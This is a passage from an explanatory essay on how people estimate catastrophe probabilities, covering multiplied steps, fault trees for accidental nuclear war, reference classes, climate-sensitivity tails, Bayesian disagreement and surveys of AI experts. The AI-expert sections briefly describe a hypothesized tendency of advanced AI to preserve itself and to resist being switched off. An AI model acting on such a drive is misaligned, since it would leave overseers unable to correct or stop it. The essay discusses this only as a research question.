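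Some events do have many requirements, and multiplying is the right way to estimate their chance. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith gave the example of a person who wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark is eating him. He also doubted that his premises missed many other routes to this kind of catastrophe, because almost any story in which AI causes one includes enormous damage and a complete loss of human power. He agreed that those two might occur together more often than he had assumed, and said he was thinking of revising premise 5.

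Yudkowsky's other example of the fallacy was Kaufman's estimate of the chance that people preserved at low temperatures after death, a practice called cryonics, would eventually be revived. Kaufman answered that he had made each step conditional on the ones before it and knew of no other likely route to revival. He also defended the method more broadly, noting that businesses often estimate the share of potential customers who will buy something by multiplying the shares that pass each stage, and that this works much better than guessing the total. However, a business can measure each stage on thousands of customers, which nobody can do for a catastrophe that has never happened.

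Yudkowsky's two examples and Kaufman's one are too few to show which method is more accurate for rare events, but people can at least use both and compare the results. For example, Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44 percent, but he gave a total of 65 percent. To make the two agree, he would have to add 21 percentage points from routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out, or change some of his numbers.

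### When dividing an event makes it seem more likely

Listing the steps that an event requires tends to lower its estimated probability, while listing the different ways it could happen tends to raise it. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from an accident" covers the same deaths as "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", but people generally judge the longer description more likely.

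Their experiments supported several predictions of the theory. People judged an event more probable when the ways it could happen were spelled out, and less probable when the alternatives were spelled out. When there were only two possibilities, people's probabilities for them added up to about 100 percent. When people judged several parts of an event separately, the probabilities tended to add up to more than the probability given to the whole event. This effect was weaker when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities. If the effect extends to extinction, a survey that asks separately about nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI will produce a higher total than one that asks about extinction from any cause.

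The probability people give an event also depends on how many events are listed. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's answers lean towards giving every listed event the same probability. They suggested that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. A later paper, *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, models a judged probability as a weighted sum of the support for an event and its equal share.

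This bias would be especially serious for very small risks. Suppose the evidence supports a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, and a person gives 80 percent of the weight to the evidence and 20 percent to an equal share for each option. If the options are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", she answers about 10 percent. If catastrophe is one of ten options, she answers about 2 percent. If five of the ten options are different kinds of catastrophe, her answers for those five total about 10 percent. In each case, the evidence contributes less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the rest comes from how the question divides the options.

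### False alarms and nuclear war

Engineers use a fault tree to keep track of both steps and routes. The unwanted event goes at the top, and the events that could lead to it branch out below. An AND joins events that must all happen, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. An OR joins events when any one of them is enough, and the analyst adds their probabilities if they are small. Hellman writes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that drawing the tree can also reveal paths to nuclear war that people might otherwise overlook.

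Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a fault tree for a war that starts when the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack. In the American system, when one kind of sensor picks up a signal, operators hold a first conference to investigate it. If another kind of sensor confirms the signal, they hold a second conference. If they are then highly confident that an attack is under way, they brief the president, who decides whether to launch missiles before the apparent attack arrives. A false alarm must get through every stage to start a war, so any one route to war looks unlikely.

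The tree built by Barrett and colleagues includes several routes to a nuclear war started by mistake. A false alarm could come in calm times or during a crisis. In a crisis, a signal from a single kind of sensor might be enough to start a war if operators could not explain it in time. Terrorists could also set off a nuclear bomb that one country mistook for an attack by the other. Barrett and colleagues estimated how often ordinary false alarms occur from American records for 1977 to 1983. The tree leaves out deliberate attacks and unauthorised launches, so even a perfect estimate from it would be lower than the full risk of nuclear war.

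A crisis makes several steps more likely at once, and an analyst who ignores this can get a total that is far too low. Suppose there is one serious false alarm every two years. In calm times, 1 in 100 of these alarms reaches the president, who then has a 1 in 100 chance of launching. Crises take up 1 percent of the time, and during them half of the alarms reach the president, who then has a 1 in 5 chance of launching. The annual risk of a launch is about 1 in 20,000 from calm times and 1 in 2,000 from crises, or 1 in 1,800 in total. An analyst who used the average probability for each step would multiply 0.5 alarms a year by 1.5 percent and 1.2 percent, and get about 1 in 11,000.

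These numbers are invented, but Barrett and colleagues kept calm and crisis separate for the same reason. Analysts disagree about whether leaders would believe a false alarm in calm times, so the researchers also ran a version of the model in which leaders never would. The tree also helps to compare ways of reducing the risk. Barrett and colleagues considered keeping each country's missile submarines further from the other's border, to give leaders more time to recognise a false alarm, and lowering alert levels part of the time. In the model, both reduced the risk of accidental war, but their effect on the risk of deliberate war needed separate study.

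### Ranges in place of single numbers

Analysts seldom know the probability of a step precisely, so Barrett and colleagues gave each step a range instead of a single number. They combined the ranges using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value at random from each range, calculates the total and repeats this many times.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) show in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that uncertainty about individual factors can greatly change the result. They ask whether we should be surprised to see no sign of other civilisations. In their simplest example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises around a given star. If each factor is 0.1, that chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it has none is about 4 in 10^44. But if each factor could be anywhere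 between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely, the probability of an empty galaxy is 21 percent.

The average number of civilisations is still 100, but much of that average now comes from a few cases in which most factors are high. The median is about 9. When several factors are low, the chance of a civilisation is lower around every star, and even 100 billion stars may not produce one.

Sandberg and colleagues then applied the idea to published estimates of the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy, 64 percent of which were above 100. They split the estimates into their factors, drew a value for each factor at random from the published ones, and multiplied the values into new totals. The new totals had a median of 100 and an average of 53 million, but 30 percent of them were below one. Although each researcher had given a single confident figure, their values together implied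 a substantial chance that the galaxy has no detectable civilisations.

For a single catastrophe, using ranges may not change the probability. If the uncertainties about the steps are unrelated, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. In the example, the chance of a civilisation around one particular star is one in a billion either way. Ranges change the answer when the same unknown factors apply to many stars or many years of risk, or when the steps' probabilities are likely to be high or low together, as with the badly handled technology. Carlsmith tried sampling from ranges for his premises and got a narrower spread than 1 to 40 percent, but noted that this missed some of the connections between the premises.

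Ranges can also create disagreement between people with the same beliefs. Suppose two people think that each of six unrelated steps could have any probability from 0 to 100 percent, with every value equally likely. The average of the possible totals is 1.6 percent, but the median is about 0.3 percent. If one person reports the average and the other the median, their estimates will differ by a factor of more than four. The average is the right figure for calculating expected deaths, because the median doesn't reflect how high the risk could be in the worst cases.

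## How background assumptions set the starting estimate

Whether people estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly or in steps, their numbers depend partly on their background model, the assumptions they start from. They use this model to judge which past cases are similar to the new one and which mechanisms matter. Someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software may never ask whether it could resist being switched off, because ordinary software doesn't. People also return to the estimate from their background model when an argument, such as a collider safety report, turns out to be flawed.

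### Which past cases to count

Suppose we expect people to build machines more capable than themselves, and want the chance that humans become extinct in the next 75 years. We could start from any of these records, using Laplace's rule for all of them except the mammals, which have a measured rate:

| Reference class | Record | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Typical mammal species | At most 1.8 extinctions per million species-years | 0.014% |
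| Years of human existence | No extinction in about 300,000 years | 0.025% |
| Feared inventions of all kinds | No extinction from 1,000 inventions (an assumed number) | 0.1% |
| Physics projects that people feared might destroy the world | No disaster in 3 projects | 20% |
| Other human species that lived at the same time as ours | 5 out of 5 extinct | 86% |

The highest estimate is more than 6,000 times the lowest. The 20 percent figure comes from the first atomic bomb and the two colliders, RHIC and the LHC. It is high because three safe outcomes are too few to move Laplace's rule far from its starting point of one half, so it doesn't mean that such projects are dangerous. A longer list of feared inventions would give a lower figure, but it would have to include inventions that hardly anyone thought could kill everyone.

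The 86 percent figure has problems too. The five species include the Neanderthals and *Homo erectus*, and nobody knows how much our species contributed to their extinction. They also disappeared over many thousands of years, so the figure doesn't measure the risk over the next 75 years. If we add the seven living species of great ape, which have so far survived alongside a more capable species, the record becomes 5 extinctions among 12 species and the estimate falls to 43 percent.

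Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects all the main interpretations of probability, not only the view that probabilities are frequencies. People who think probabilities are just degrees of belief can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but that leaves them without guidance on what to believe. Hájek suggests treating every probability as conditional. The chance of extinction given another 75 years of human existence and the chance given the arrival of a more capable species can then both be correct. He concedes that we still have to decide which one should guide us. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that the real difficulty is working out which facts about the world should constrain a degree of belief.

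The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a well-known rule: use the narrowest reference class that has reliable statistics. But a narrower class has fewer members, and the rule sets no minimum. Two narrow classes can also give different estimates. For example, advanced AI would be a new technology and might also be a more capable competitor, but no past case was both.

Insurers and weather forecasters can try several ways of grouping past cases and see which predicts best. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem of choosing a grouping for people who make many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. Human extinction is an individual case, so by this argument they can't solve it for estimates of extinction risk.

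### Giving weight to more than one model

Nobody has to choose one model and reject all the others. Suppose a woman considers two models of advanced AI. In the competitor model, AI resembles a more capable species, and the chance of extinction is 30 percent. In the technology model, AI resembles earlier inventions, and the chance is 0.01 percent. If she gives the competitor model a weight of 10 percent and the technology model 90 percent, her overall estimate is

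0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 0.01% = 3.009%

Almost all of her total comes from the model she thinks is probably wrong. Doubling the technology model's figure would raise the total by only 0.009 percentage points.

Her friend accepts both models' figures but thinks the overall risk is 0.1 percent. To be consistent, he must give the competitor model a weight of about 0.3 percent. The weight couldn't exceed 0.33 percent even if the risk under the technology model were zero. They can therefore discuss whether he has good reason to be 99.7 percent sure that the competitor model is wrong, instead of arguing about whether the risk is 3 percent or 0.1 percent.

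That level of confidence sounds hard to defend, but he could reply in two ways. He could ask why the competitor model deserves a 10 percent weight, since anyone can invent a model in which a catastrophe is likely. Or he could accept that weight but reject the 30 percent risk, perhaps because many species survive alongside humans. If he thinks the competitor model implies a risk of only 1 percent, his overall estimate is 0.11 percent, close to where he began.

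Mixing models also changes an optimist's estimate by a much larger factor than a pessimist's. An optimist who believed only the technology model and now gives the competitor model a 10 percent weight raises her estimate 300-fold, from 0.01 to 3 percent. A pessimist who believed only the competitor model and now gives the technology model the same weight lowers his from 30 to 27 percent. Optimists may distrust this result, which depends on how the estimates are averaged. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights would give the optimist 0.023 percent. That method is one way to combine several people's opinions, but if the weights are one person's credences about which model is right, the rules of probability require the ordinary average.

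### Two curves for extreme climate change

In a dispute about climate change, the economists Martin Weitzman and William Nordhaus used much the same science but made different assumptions about outcomes beyond the data. Much of the dispute concerned climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C.

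In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) took this to mean a 50 percent chance of at least 3°C and a 15 percent chance of at least 4.5°C. He then fitted two standard curves to these points. One was a Pareto distribution, a power law like the one for wars, in which each doubling of the warming divides the probability by about eight. Statisticians call this a fat tail. The other was the normal distribution, or bell curve, which has a thin tail because each doubling divides the probability by more than the last.

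| Warming of at least | Fat tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 7 in 10 million |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 3 in 10 billion |

Two people who agree on the chances of exceeding 3°C and 4.5°C can therefore differ by a factor of 20,000 on the chance of exceeding 10°C. Weitzman had some evidence for the fat tail. Across 22 published estimates of climate sensitivity, the level with a 5 percent chance of being exceeded was typically 6.4°C. The fat-tailed curve puts this level at 6.5°C, and the thin-tailed curve puts it at 5.4°C. But he said this evidence might be worth very little, and it doesn't show whether the curve keeps its shape out to 10°C. The IPCC's 2021 report narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C, which lowers the chance of exceeding 4.5°C but doesn't settle which curve to use above that level.

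Weitzman expected a fat tail mainly because the planet had left the range of past experience. For 800,000 years, carbon dioxide stayed between about 180 and 300 parts per million. By 2011 it was above 390, and it had risen more in ten years than in any earlier thousand-year period. He argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that uncertainty about the model itself fattens the tail, even after people have learned what they can from the data.

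If there is a 10 percent chance that the bell curve for climate sensitivity should be twice as wide, the chance that sensitivity is at least 10°C rises from 7 in 10 million to about 1 in 1,300. Almost all of that chance comes from the wider curve.

Weitzman then proved what he called the Dismal Theorem. Under certain conditions, the expected loss from a catastrophe is infinite, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer works. He concluded that anyone who uses such an analysis for climate change should explain why it can leave out the tail. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) replied that these conditions do not hold in many of the situations people face.

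Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, explained the conditions with a simplified version. Let c be the amount people have to consume. Suppose that, as c approaches zero, its probability density is proportional to c^k and the harm is proportional to c^(1 − α), where α is greater than 1. A low k means a fat tail, and a high α means that harm rises steeply as people approach having nothing. Multiplying the two and adding up over all small values of c gives a finite total only if

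k + 2 > α

The expected loss is finite when k = 1.5 and α = 2.5, but infinite when k = 1 and α = 3.5. So a fat tail alone isn't enough to make the expected loss infinite, because it also depends on how bad we think the worst outcomes are.

Nordhaus thought the theorem's assumption about harm was unrealistic because it implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. He suggested treating a total loss of consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, so that the expected loss is no longer infinite.

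He also looked for evidence about the tail, using the climates of the distant past to set an upper limit on climate sensitivity. In past economic disasters, he found that large falls in consumption were too rare to meet the theorem's conditions. Using those disasters as evidence was partly a choice of reference class. They are a natural comparison for someone who thinks of climate change as a threat to the economy. They are less reassuring to someone who shares Weitzman's view that greenhouse gases are far outside their natural range, because none of them happened under those conditions.

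Nordhaus and Weitzman were closer on practical matters than their argument about infinity suggests. Nordhaus agreed that rare events can strongly affect the best policy, and gave the example of how far from a fault to allow buildings. Planning for ever rarer earthquakes might raise the limit from 100 metres to a larger distance and then stop raising it, in which case the tail matters but there is still a best answer. If the limit keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, there is no best answer. Nordhaus denied only that anyone had yet found a real case where the limit keeps growing like this. Weitzman said he cared much more about the basic ideas than about his particular formula.

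Nordhaus and Weitzman still differed over how much damage extreme warming would do. In Nordhaus's economic model, warming of 10°C reduces world output by 19 percent. After two centuries of 2 percent annual growth, output would be 44 times today's level instead of 55 times. With damage this mild, even a fat tail would make little difference to policy. Weitzman found this damage estimate unconvincing, though he noted that Nordhaus had never meant the formula to cover such high temperatures.

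### What people who disagree about AI assume

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, to look for the assumptions behind disagreements about AI. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The correlations between their answers suggested two outlooks. People who see AI as a controllable tool compare it to other software, expect future systems to have no goals of their own, and tend to think people overstate catastrophic risks. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent compare it to a species and expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The two groups therefore start from different reference classes.

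The two sides overlap. In the survey, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about 20 percent must have agreed with both.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing AI safety research. Only 21 percent of the experts knew at least a fair amount about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", or ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others.

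This is weak evidence that learning about the research makes people more worried. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. People who already worry about AI may also be more likely to read about it. Field gave each participant one of four short texts, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and an ordinary news article, and found no significant change in their beliefs. However, a short text is a weak test, and only 87 people got past that stage.

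About 90 percent of the people Field contacted did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI safety. Most of the roughly ten safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Field also reports how much people agreed with statements, not how probable they thought extinction was, so we can't tell how far apart the two groups' estimates would be.

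In the September 2026 revision of *Why They Disagree* (2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong analysed 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast. Two AI language models separately extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and a third combined the results. The models then compared optimists with pessimists in pairs, including people who had never met, and looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the pair settled their other differences.

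| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

These figures are for existential risk, and definitions account for the rest. The guests talked a lot about facts but disagreed more about causes and forecasts. Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project, which brought opposing experts together for months, also found that values were not the main source of disagreement.

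A comparison of two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, shows how background assumptions affect the argument. LeCun said that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and he expected personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy said that an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance. The comparison classed this as a factual disagreement, but the two could agree about every past technology and still disagree about whether those technologies are a guide to AI. Some disagreements counted as factual may therefore be about which reference class to use.

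The guests on one podcast don't represent everyone who works on AI, and what they say in an interview may not be what convinced them. The language models also had to fill in at least one unstated premise for 76 percent of the conclusions. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them, but premises that the speaker never stated are hard to check.

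Even so, Koçak and colleagues found a division much like Field's in their podcast analysis. They describe a debate between people who see AI as something its makers design and can control, and people who think its abilities and failures will emerge in ways its makers can't foresee. Unfamiliarity with the arguments can't fully explain this division, because LeCun has debated them in public for years.

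### One chain of reasoning or several perspectives

People who agree about the models can still disagree about how much influence an uncertain one should have. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes two approaches in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person builds a single model, makes a best guess at each part and accepts the resulting conclusion. In cluster thinking, the person looks at a decision from several perspectives and limits the influence of the uncertain ones, however extreme their conclusions.

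He illustrates this with a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each would save per dollar, then reduces the estimates to allow for doubt. She halves the vaccine charity's figure twice, leaving a quarter of it. She cuts the space charity's figure by 95, 75, 80 and 95 percent in turn, leaving 1 part in 8,000. The space charity still has the higher estimate if its original figure was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's, which is easy to reach when the benefits include all the people who might ever live in space. A cluster thinker counts this result as one point in the space charity's favour. But she chooses the vaccine charity because it is a better organisation, has more support from experts and belongs to a type of charity with a better record.

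The best argument for cluster thinking is that a single mistake can ruin a long chain of reasoning. Karnofsky mentions the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, which depends on ten propositions with probabilities of 50 to 80 percent each. If one of those probabilities should have been 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson left out an unlikely condition, the answer is badly wrong. When one part of a forecasting system disagrees with all the others by a factor of 10 billion, the most likely explanation is a programming error. Reducing an estimate to allow for mistakes may not help enough, because the same fallible person has to guess the size of the reduction.

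But cluster thinking relies on experts, past records and common sense, which are least reliable when something has no precedent. Sequence thinking can lead people to true conclusions that sound strange, and it lets others see and criticise each assumption. Karnofsky says he at first resisted several ideas because they looked like naive chains of logic, but later found them important. They included some views about which global catastrophes are most worrying. He thinks the world needs more sequence thinking and uses it to explore questions, but he prefers cluster thinking for most final decisions.

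A sequence thinker would multiply the 3 percent estimate from the mixed models by eight billion lives and act on the result. A cluster thinker could accept the arithmetic and still refuse to let the competitor model determine her decision. Karnofsky stresses that cluster thinking is meant to produce better decisions rather than more accurate beliefs, and that it doesn't turn an uncertain probability into a very low one. Repeating the same argument more carefully is unlikely to change the cluster thinker's mind, but she would give it more weight if other arguments, starting from different assumptions, led to the same conclusion.

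## Why new evidence can leave the disagreement in place

Bayes' rule shows how much new evidence it would take to bring together the estimates of people who start from different background models. Suppose a sceptic gives a catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance this century and her friend gives it 20 percent. Her odds are 1 to 999 and his are 1 to 4. To reach his 20 percent, she would need evidence about 250 times more probable if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, which is a likelihood ratio of 250. Three independent pieces of evidence would be enough if each had a likelihood ratio of 6.3.

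Any evidence that moves her should also move him. If both learn something with a likelihood ratio of 10, she rises to 1 percent and he rises to 71 percent. They interpret the evidence identically, but the gap between their estimates grows from 20 percentage points to 70. Bayes' rule multiplies both people's odds by the same number, so his odds are still 250 times hers.

The same thing happens when the news is good. Suppose they learn something that is 1,000 times more probable if there will be no catastrophe than if there will be one. His estimate falls to about 1 in 4,000 and hers to about 1 in a million. Their estimates now differ by less than a thirtieth of a percentage point. But with eight billion people alive, his still implies 2 million expected deaths and hers 8,000.

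The starting estimate therefore matters a lot when the evidence is weak. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* argues that when a risk is hard to analyse, evidence and arguments can move people only so far from their first impression. It suggests that some people who are very worried about AI start near 50 percent. They ask how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone, as if only evidence could lower the probability.

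### How far people can expect their own estimates to move

A coherent person's credence today equals the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If that average were higher than her present credence, she would already have reason to raise her credence. This limits the probability she can assign to ever sharing her friend's view.

Let q be the probability that the sceptic's credence ever reaches 20 percent, and suppose we record it the first time it does. If it never does, we record where it ends up, which can't be below zero. The average of the recorded credences is therefore at least q × 20%. It must also equal her present credence of 0.1 percent, so

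q ≤ 0.1% ÷ 20% = 0.5%

In an essay written after his report on AI, Carlsmith gives the general rule that the chance of a credence ever rising x-fold is at most 1/x. He applies it to Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 5 million. Someone with that estimate can expect at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it above 0.2 percent.

A large fall in an estimate can be much more likely than a large rise. Someone who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 25 percent, and expects the evidence to settle the question eventually, should think there is a 75 percent chance that her estimate will end up near zero. This doesn't mean that 25 percent is too high now, because there is also a 25 percent chance that her estimate will rise to nearly 100 percent.

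The rule also applies to people who say what would change their minds. Suppose the sceptic says she would go above 1 percent if a leading scientific journal published the case for AI risk. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance of that, her estimate should already be above 0.1 percent. Carlsmith thinks he made a similar mistake. He originally gave 5 percent to catastrophe and 65 percent to the relevant AI systems existing, which implies about an 8 percent chance of catastrophe if they exist. He later realised that he expected to be much more frightened when he saw them than an 8 percent chance would justify.

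People can still predict that they will become more worried. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river that has an 80 percent chance of leading to a waterfall. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their chance of dying is 8 percent. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile ahead will say so. The passengers therefore have an 80 percent chance of seeing no sign and raising their estimate to 10 percent. The rule allows at most an 80 percent chance of a rise from 8 to 10 percent, because 8 divided by 10 is 0.8.

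All this assumes that a person trusts her future judgement. Someone with a fear of flying may know that she will think a crash likely once she is on board, but that gives her no reason to believe it now.

### When shared evidence must produce agreement

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people with different priors will eventually agree if they watch the same endless sequence of events, update by Bayes' rule, and meet one further condition. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in “Merging of Opinions” and “Rational Learning”*, say that the two must agree on which events are possible. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that their probabilities for everything still to come will then almost certainly converge.

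The condition is stricter than it sounds, because it covers endless sequences as well as single events. Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads 50 percent of the time and another is certain that it does so 60 percent of the time. Both think any result of the next thousand flips is possible, but each gives zero probability to the long-run frequency the other expects, so they will never agree. If each gave even a 1 percent chance to the other's figure, they would come to agree after enough flips.

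The theorem offers little help with very small risks of catastrophe. It puts no limit on how long agreement might take, and as the record of years without nuclear war shows, people may need centuries of data to distinguish two low risks. Extinction would end the sequence of observations. The theorem also guarantees agreement only in percentage points, so two people's estimates could meet that standard and still differ by a factor of 250.

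*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) identified another problem, which is that people who agree about future observations may still disagree about what they mean. Suppose Anna and Ben will see an endless series of test results on whether a technology is dangerous. Anna is almost certain that 70 percent of the results will be alarming if it is dangerous and 30 percent if it is safe. Ben is almost certain that the figures are 75 and 25 percent. Each leaves a tiny chance that the tests reveal nothing about the danger, in which case any percentage of alarming results is equally likely.

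If 70 percent of the results are alarming, Anna becomes nearly certain that the technology is dangerous. Ben had expected 75 or 25 percent, so he decides that the tests are uninformative and keeps his original view. If 75 percent are alarming, Ben becomes nearly certain and Anna keeps her original view. Before the tests begin, each is almost sure of learning the truth and almost sure that the other won't. If they start with credences of one third and two thirds, their final credences differ by at least about a third, even though they saw the same results and agree on how likely the next one is to be alarming.

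Acemoglu and colleagues proved that, for every standard model in which people are certain what the evidence means, some arbitrarily small doubt about its meaning will produce lasting disagreement. In one class of models, however, people still come to agree if the doubts have thin tails, like a bell curve, but not if they have fat tails, like a power law. People's views can stay close together for a long time before they diverge.

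People can reasonably change their minds about what evidence means. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue at every site in the country would suggest that the instruments were faulty.

### When the same fact moves people apart

Two people can see the same evidence and rationally become more confident in opposing views, though psychologists have often treated this as irrational. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) explain how in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*. If the two people agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, they must move in the same direction. But they can move in opposite directions if the evidence also depends on something else about which they disagree.

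Jern and colleagues' main example is an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one concluding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Both groups became more confident in their original views. Lord, Ross and Lepper attributed this to biased reasoning, but Jern and colleagues constructed a case in which perfect Bayesians would also become more confident in opposing views after seeing the same evidence.

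Alice thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the death penalty deters crime, and an 80 percent chance that most experts think it doesn't. Bob holds the opposite view on both questions. They agree that if the experts are right, each study has a 90 percent chance of reaching the correct conclusion. If the experts are wrong, their bias makes each study equally likely to reach either conclusion.

The chance of seeing one study against deterrence and then one in favour is 9 percent if the experts are right (0.9 × 0.1) and 25 percent if they are wrong (0.5 × 0.5). The mixed results are therefore evidence that the experts are wrong. Alice thinks the experts reject deterrence, so her credence in deterrence rises from 80 to 88 percent. Bob thinks they accept it, so his falls from 20 to 12 percent.

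Jern and colleagues argue that the results alone can't show that anyone in the experiment was irrational, but they don't claim that the people in it reasoned this way. They also checked whether beliefs move apart only when the probabilities are carefully chosen. When they drew the probabilities at random for the kinds of problem in which this can happen, the beliefs moved apart in about 5 to 12 percent of trials.

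In a 1991 experiment by Scott Plous, people read about a real breakdown in nuclear power technology that operators had safely contained. Supporters of nuclear power became more certain that it was safe, and opponents became more certain that it was dangerous. One suggested explanation is that supporters thought breakdowns were normal and a safe plant would contain them, while opponents thought a safe plant wouldn't have them.

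### Two readings of a nuclear near miss

Nuclear weapons raise the same question with far more at stake. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) reproduces a list of 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which nuclear weapons were nearly used. In one of them, on 3 June 1980, a computer chip failed at the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command, and its computers indicated that the Soviet Union had launched a massive attack. Operators took some time to establish that the alarm was false.

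In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to compare two theories of dangerous technology. According to high reliability theory, well-designed organisations can run hazardous systems extremely safely. They can make a reliable system out of unreliable parts by adding backups, training constantly and learning from mistakes. According to normal accidents theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed, serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. "Complex" means that failures interact in ways the operators don't expect, and "tightly coupled" means that each failure affects the next part before anyone can step in.

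Neither theory gives a probability for a near miss, but we can assume some numbers to see how their supporters might reason. Suppose Ruth and Paul agree that the system is either dangerous, with a 10 percent chance of starting an accidental nuclear war in a decade, or safe, with a 0.1 percent chance. They also agree that a dangerous system has a 50 percent chance of a serious false alarm in a decade, and that operators catch 80 percent of such alarms in time.

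Ruth and Paul disagree about what a safe system would look like. Ruth, who accepts normal accidents theory, thinks that catching an alarm depends mostly on luck, so a safe system must have very few alarms. Paul, who accepts high reliability theory, thinks that every large system has alarms and that a safe one catches almost all of them. They learn that there was one false alarm in the past decade and that operators caught it.

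| | Ruth (normal accidents) | Paul (high reliability) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a caught alarm if the system is dangerous | 50% × 80% = 40% | 50% × 80% = 40% |
| Chance of a caught alarm if the system is safe | 0.5% × 80% = 0.4% | 50% × 99.8% = 49.9% |
| Likelihood ratio in favour of danger | 100 | 0.8 |
| Credence in danger before | 10% | 10% |
| Credence in danger after | 92% | 8% |

Ruth and Paul started with the same credence, learned the same fact and applied the same rule. Ruth now thinks the system is almost certainly dangerous, while Paul is slightly more confident than before that it is safe.

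Paul is reassured much less than Ruth is worried, because even a dangerous system catches most false alarms. If all 13 incidents on the list were separate tests of the same safeguards, together they would favour safety by about 18 to 1 on his assumptions. But several were military crises rather than false alarms, and one was a failed coup, so they did not all test the same safeguards.

The details of an incident can be more informative than the fact that it ended safely. In 1961, an American bomber jettisoned two nuclear bombs over Goldsboro, North Carolina. According to Borrie, one started the process of detonating, and a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion after every other safety system had failed. Suppose a bomb had four independent safeguards, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing in an accident. The chance that exactly three would fail is about 4 in a million. Someone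 who had trusted the safeguards because there were several should conclude that they were less independent, or less reliable, than she thought.

Sagan gives a reason to expect this in *Limits of safety*, a summary of his research. Extra safety devices in a complex organisation often create hidden ways for several parts to fail together. He also thought that organisations learn too little from near-accidents because their members have their own interests to protect. Borrie reports that Sagan found all the characteristics described by normal accidents theory in the American nuclear system. Sagan concluded that people who expect countries to manage nuclear weapons safely forever should have to prove their case rather than rely on "a perfect safety record that never really existed".

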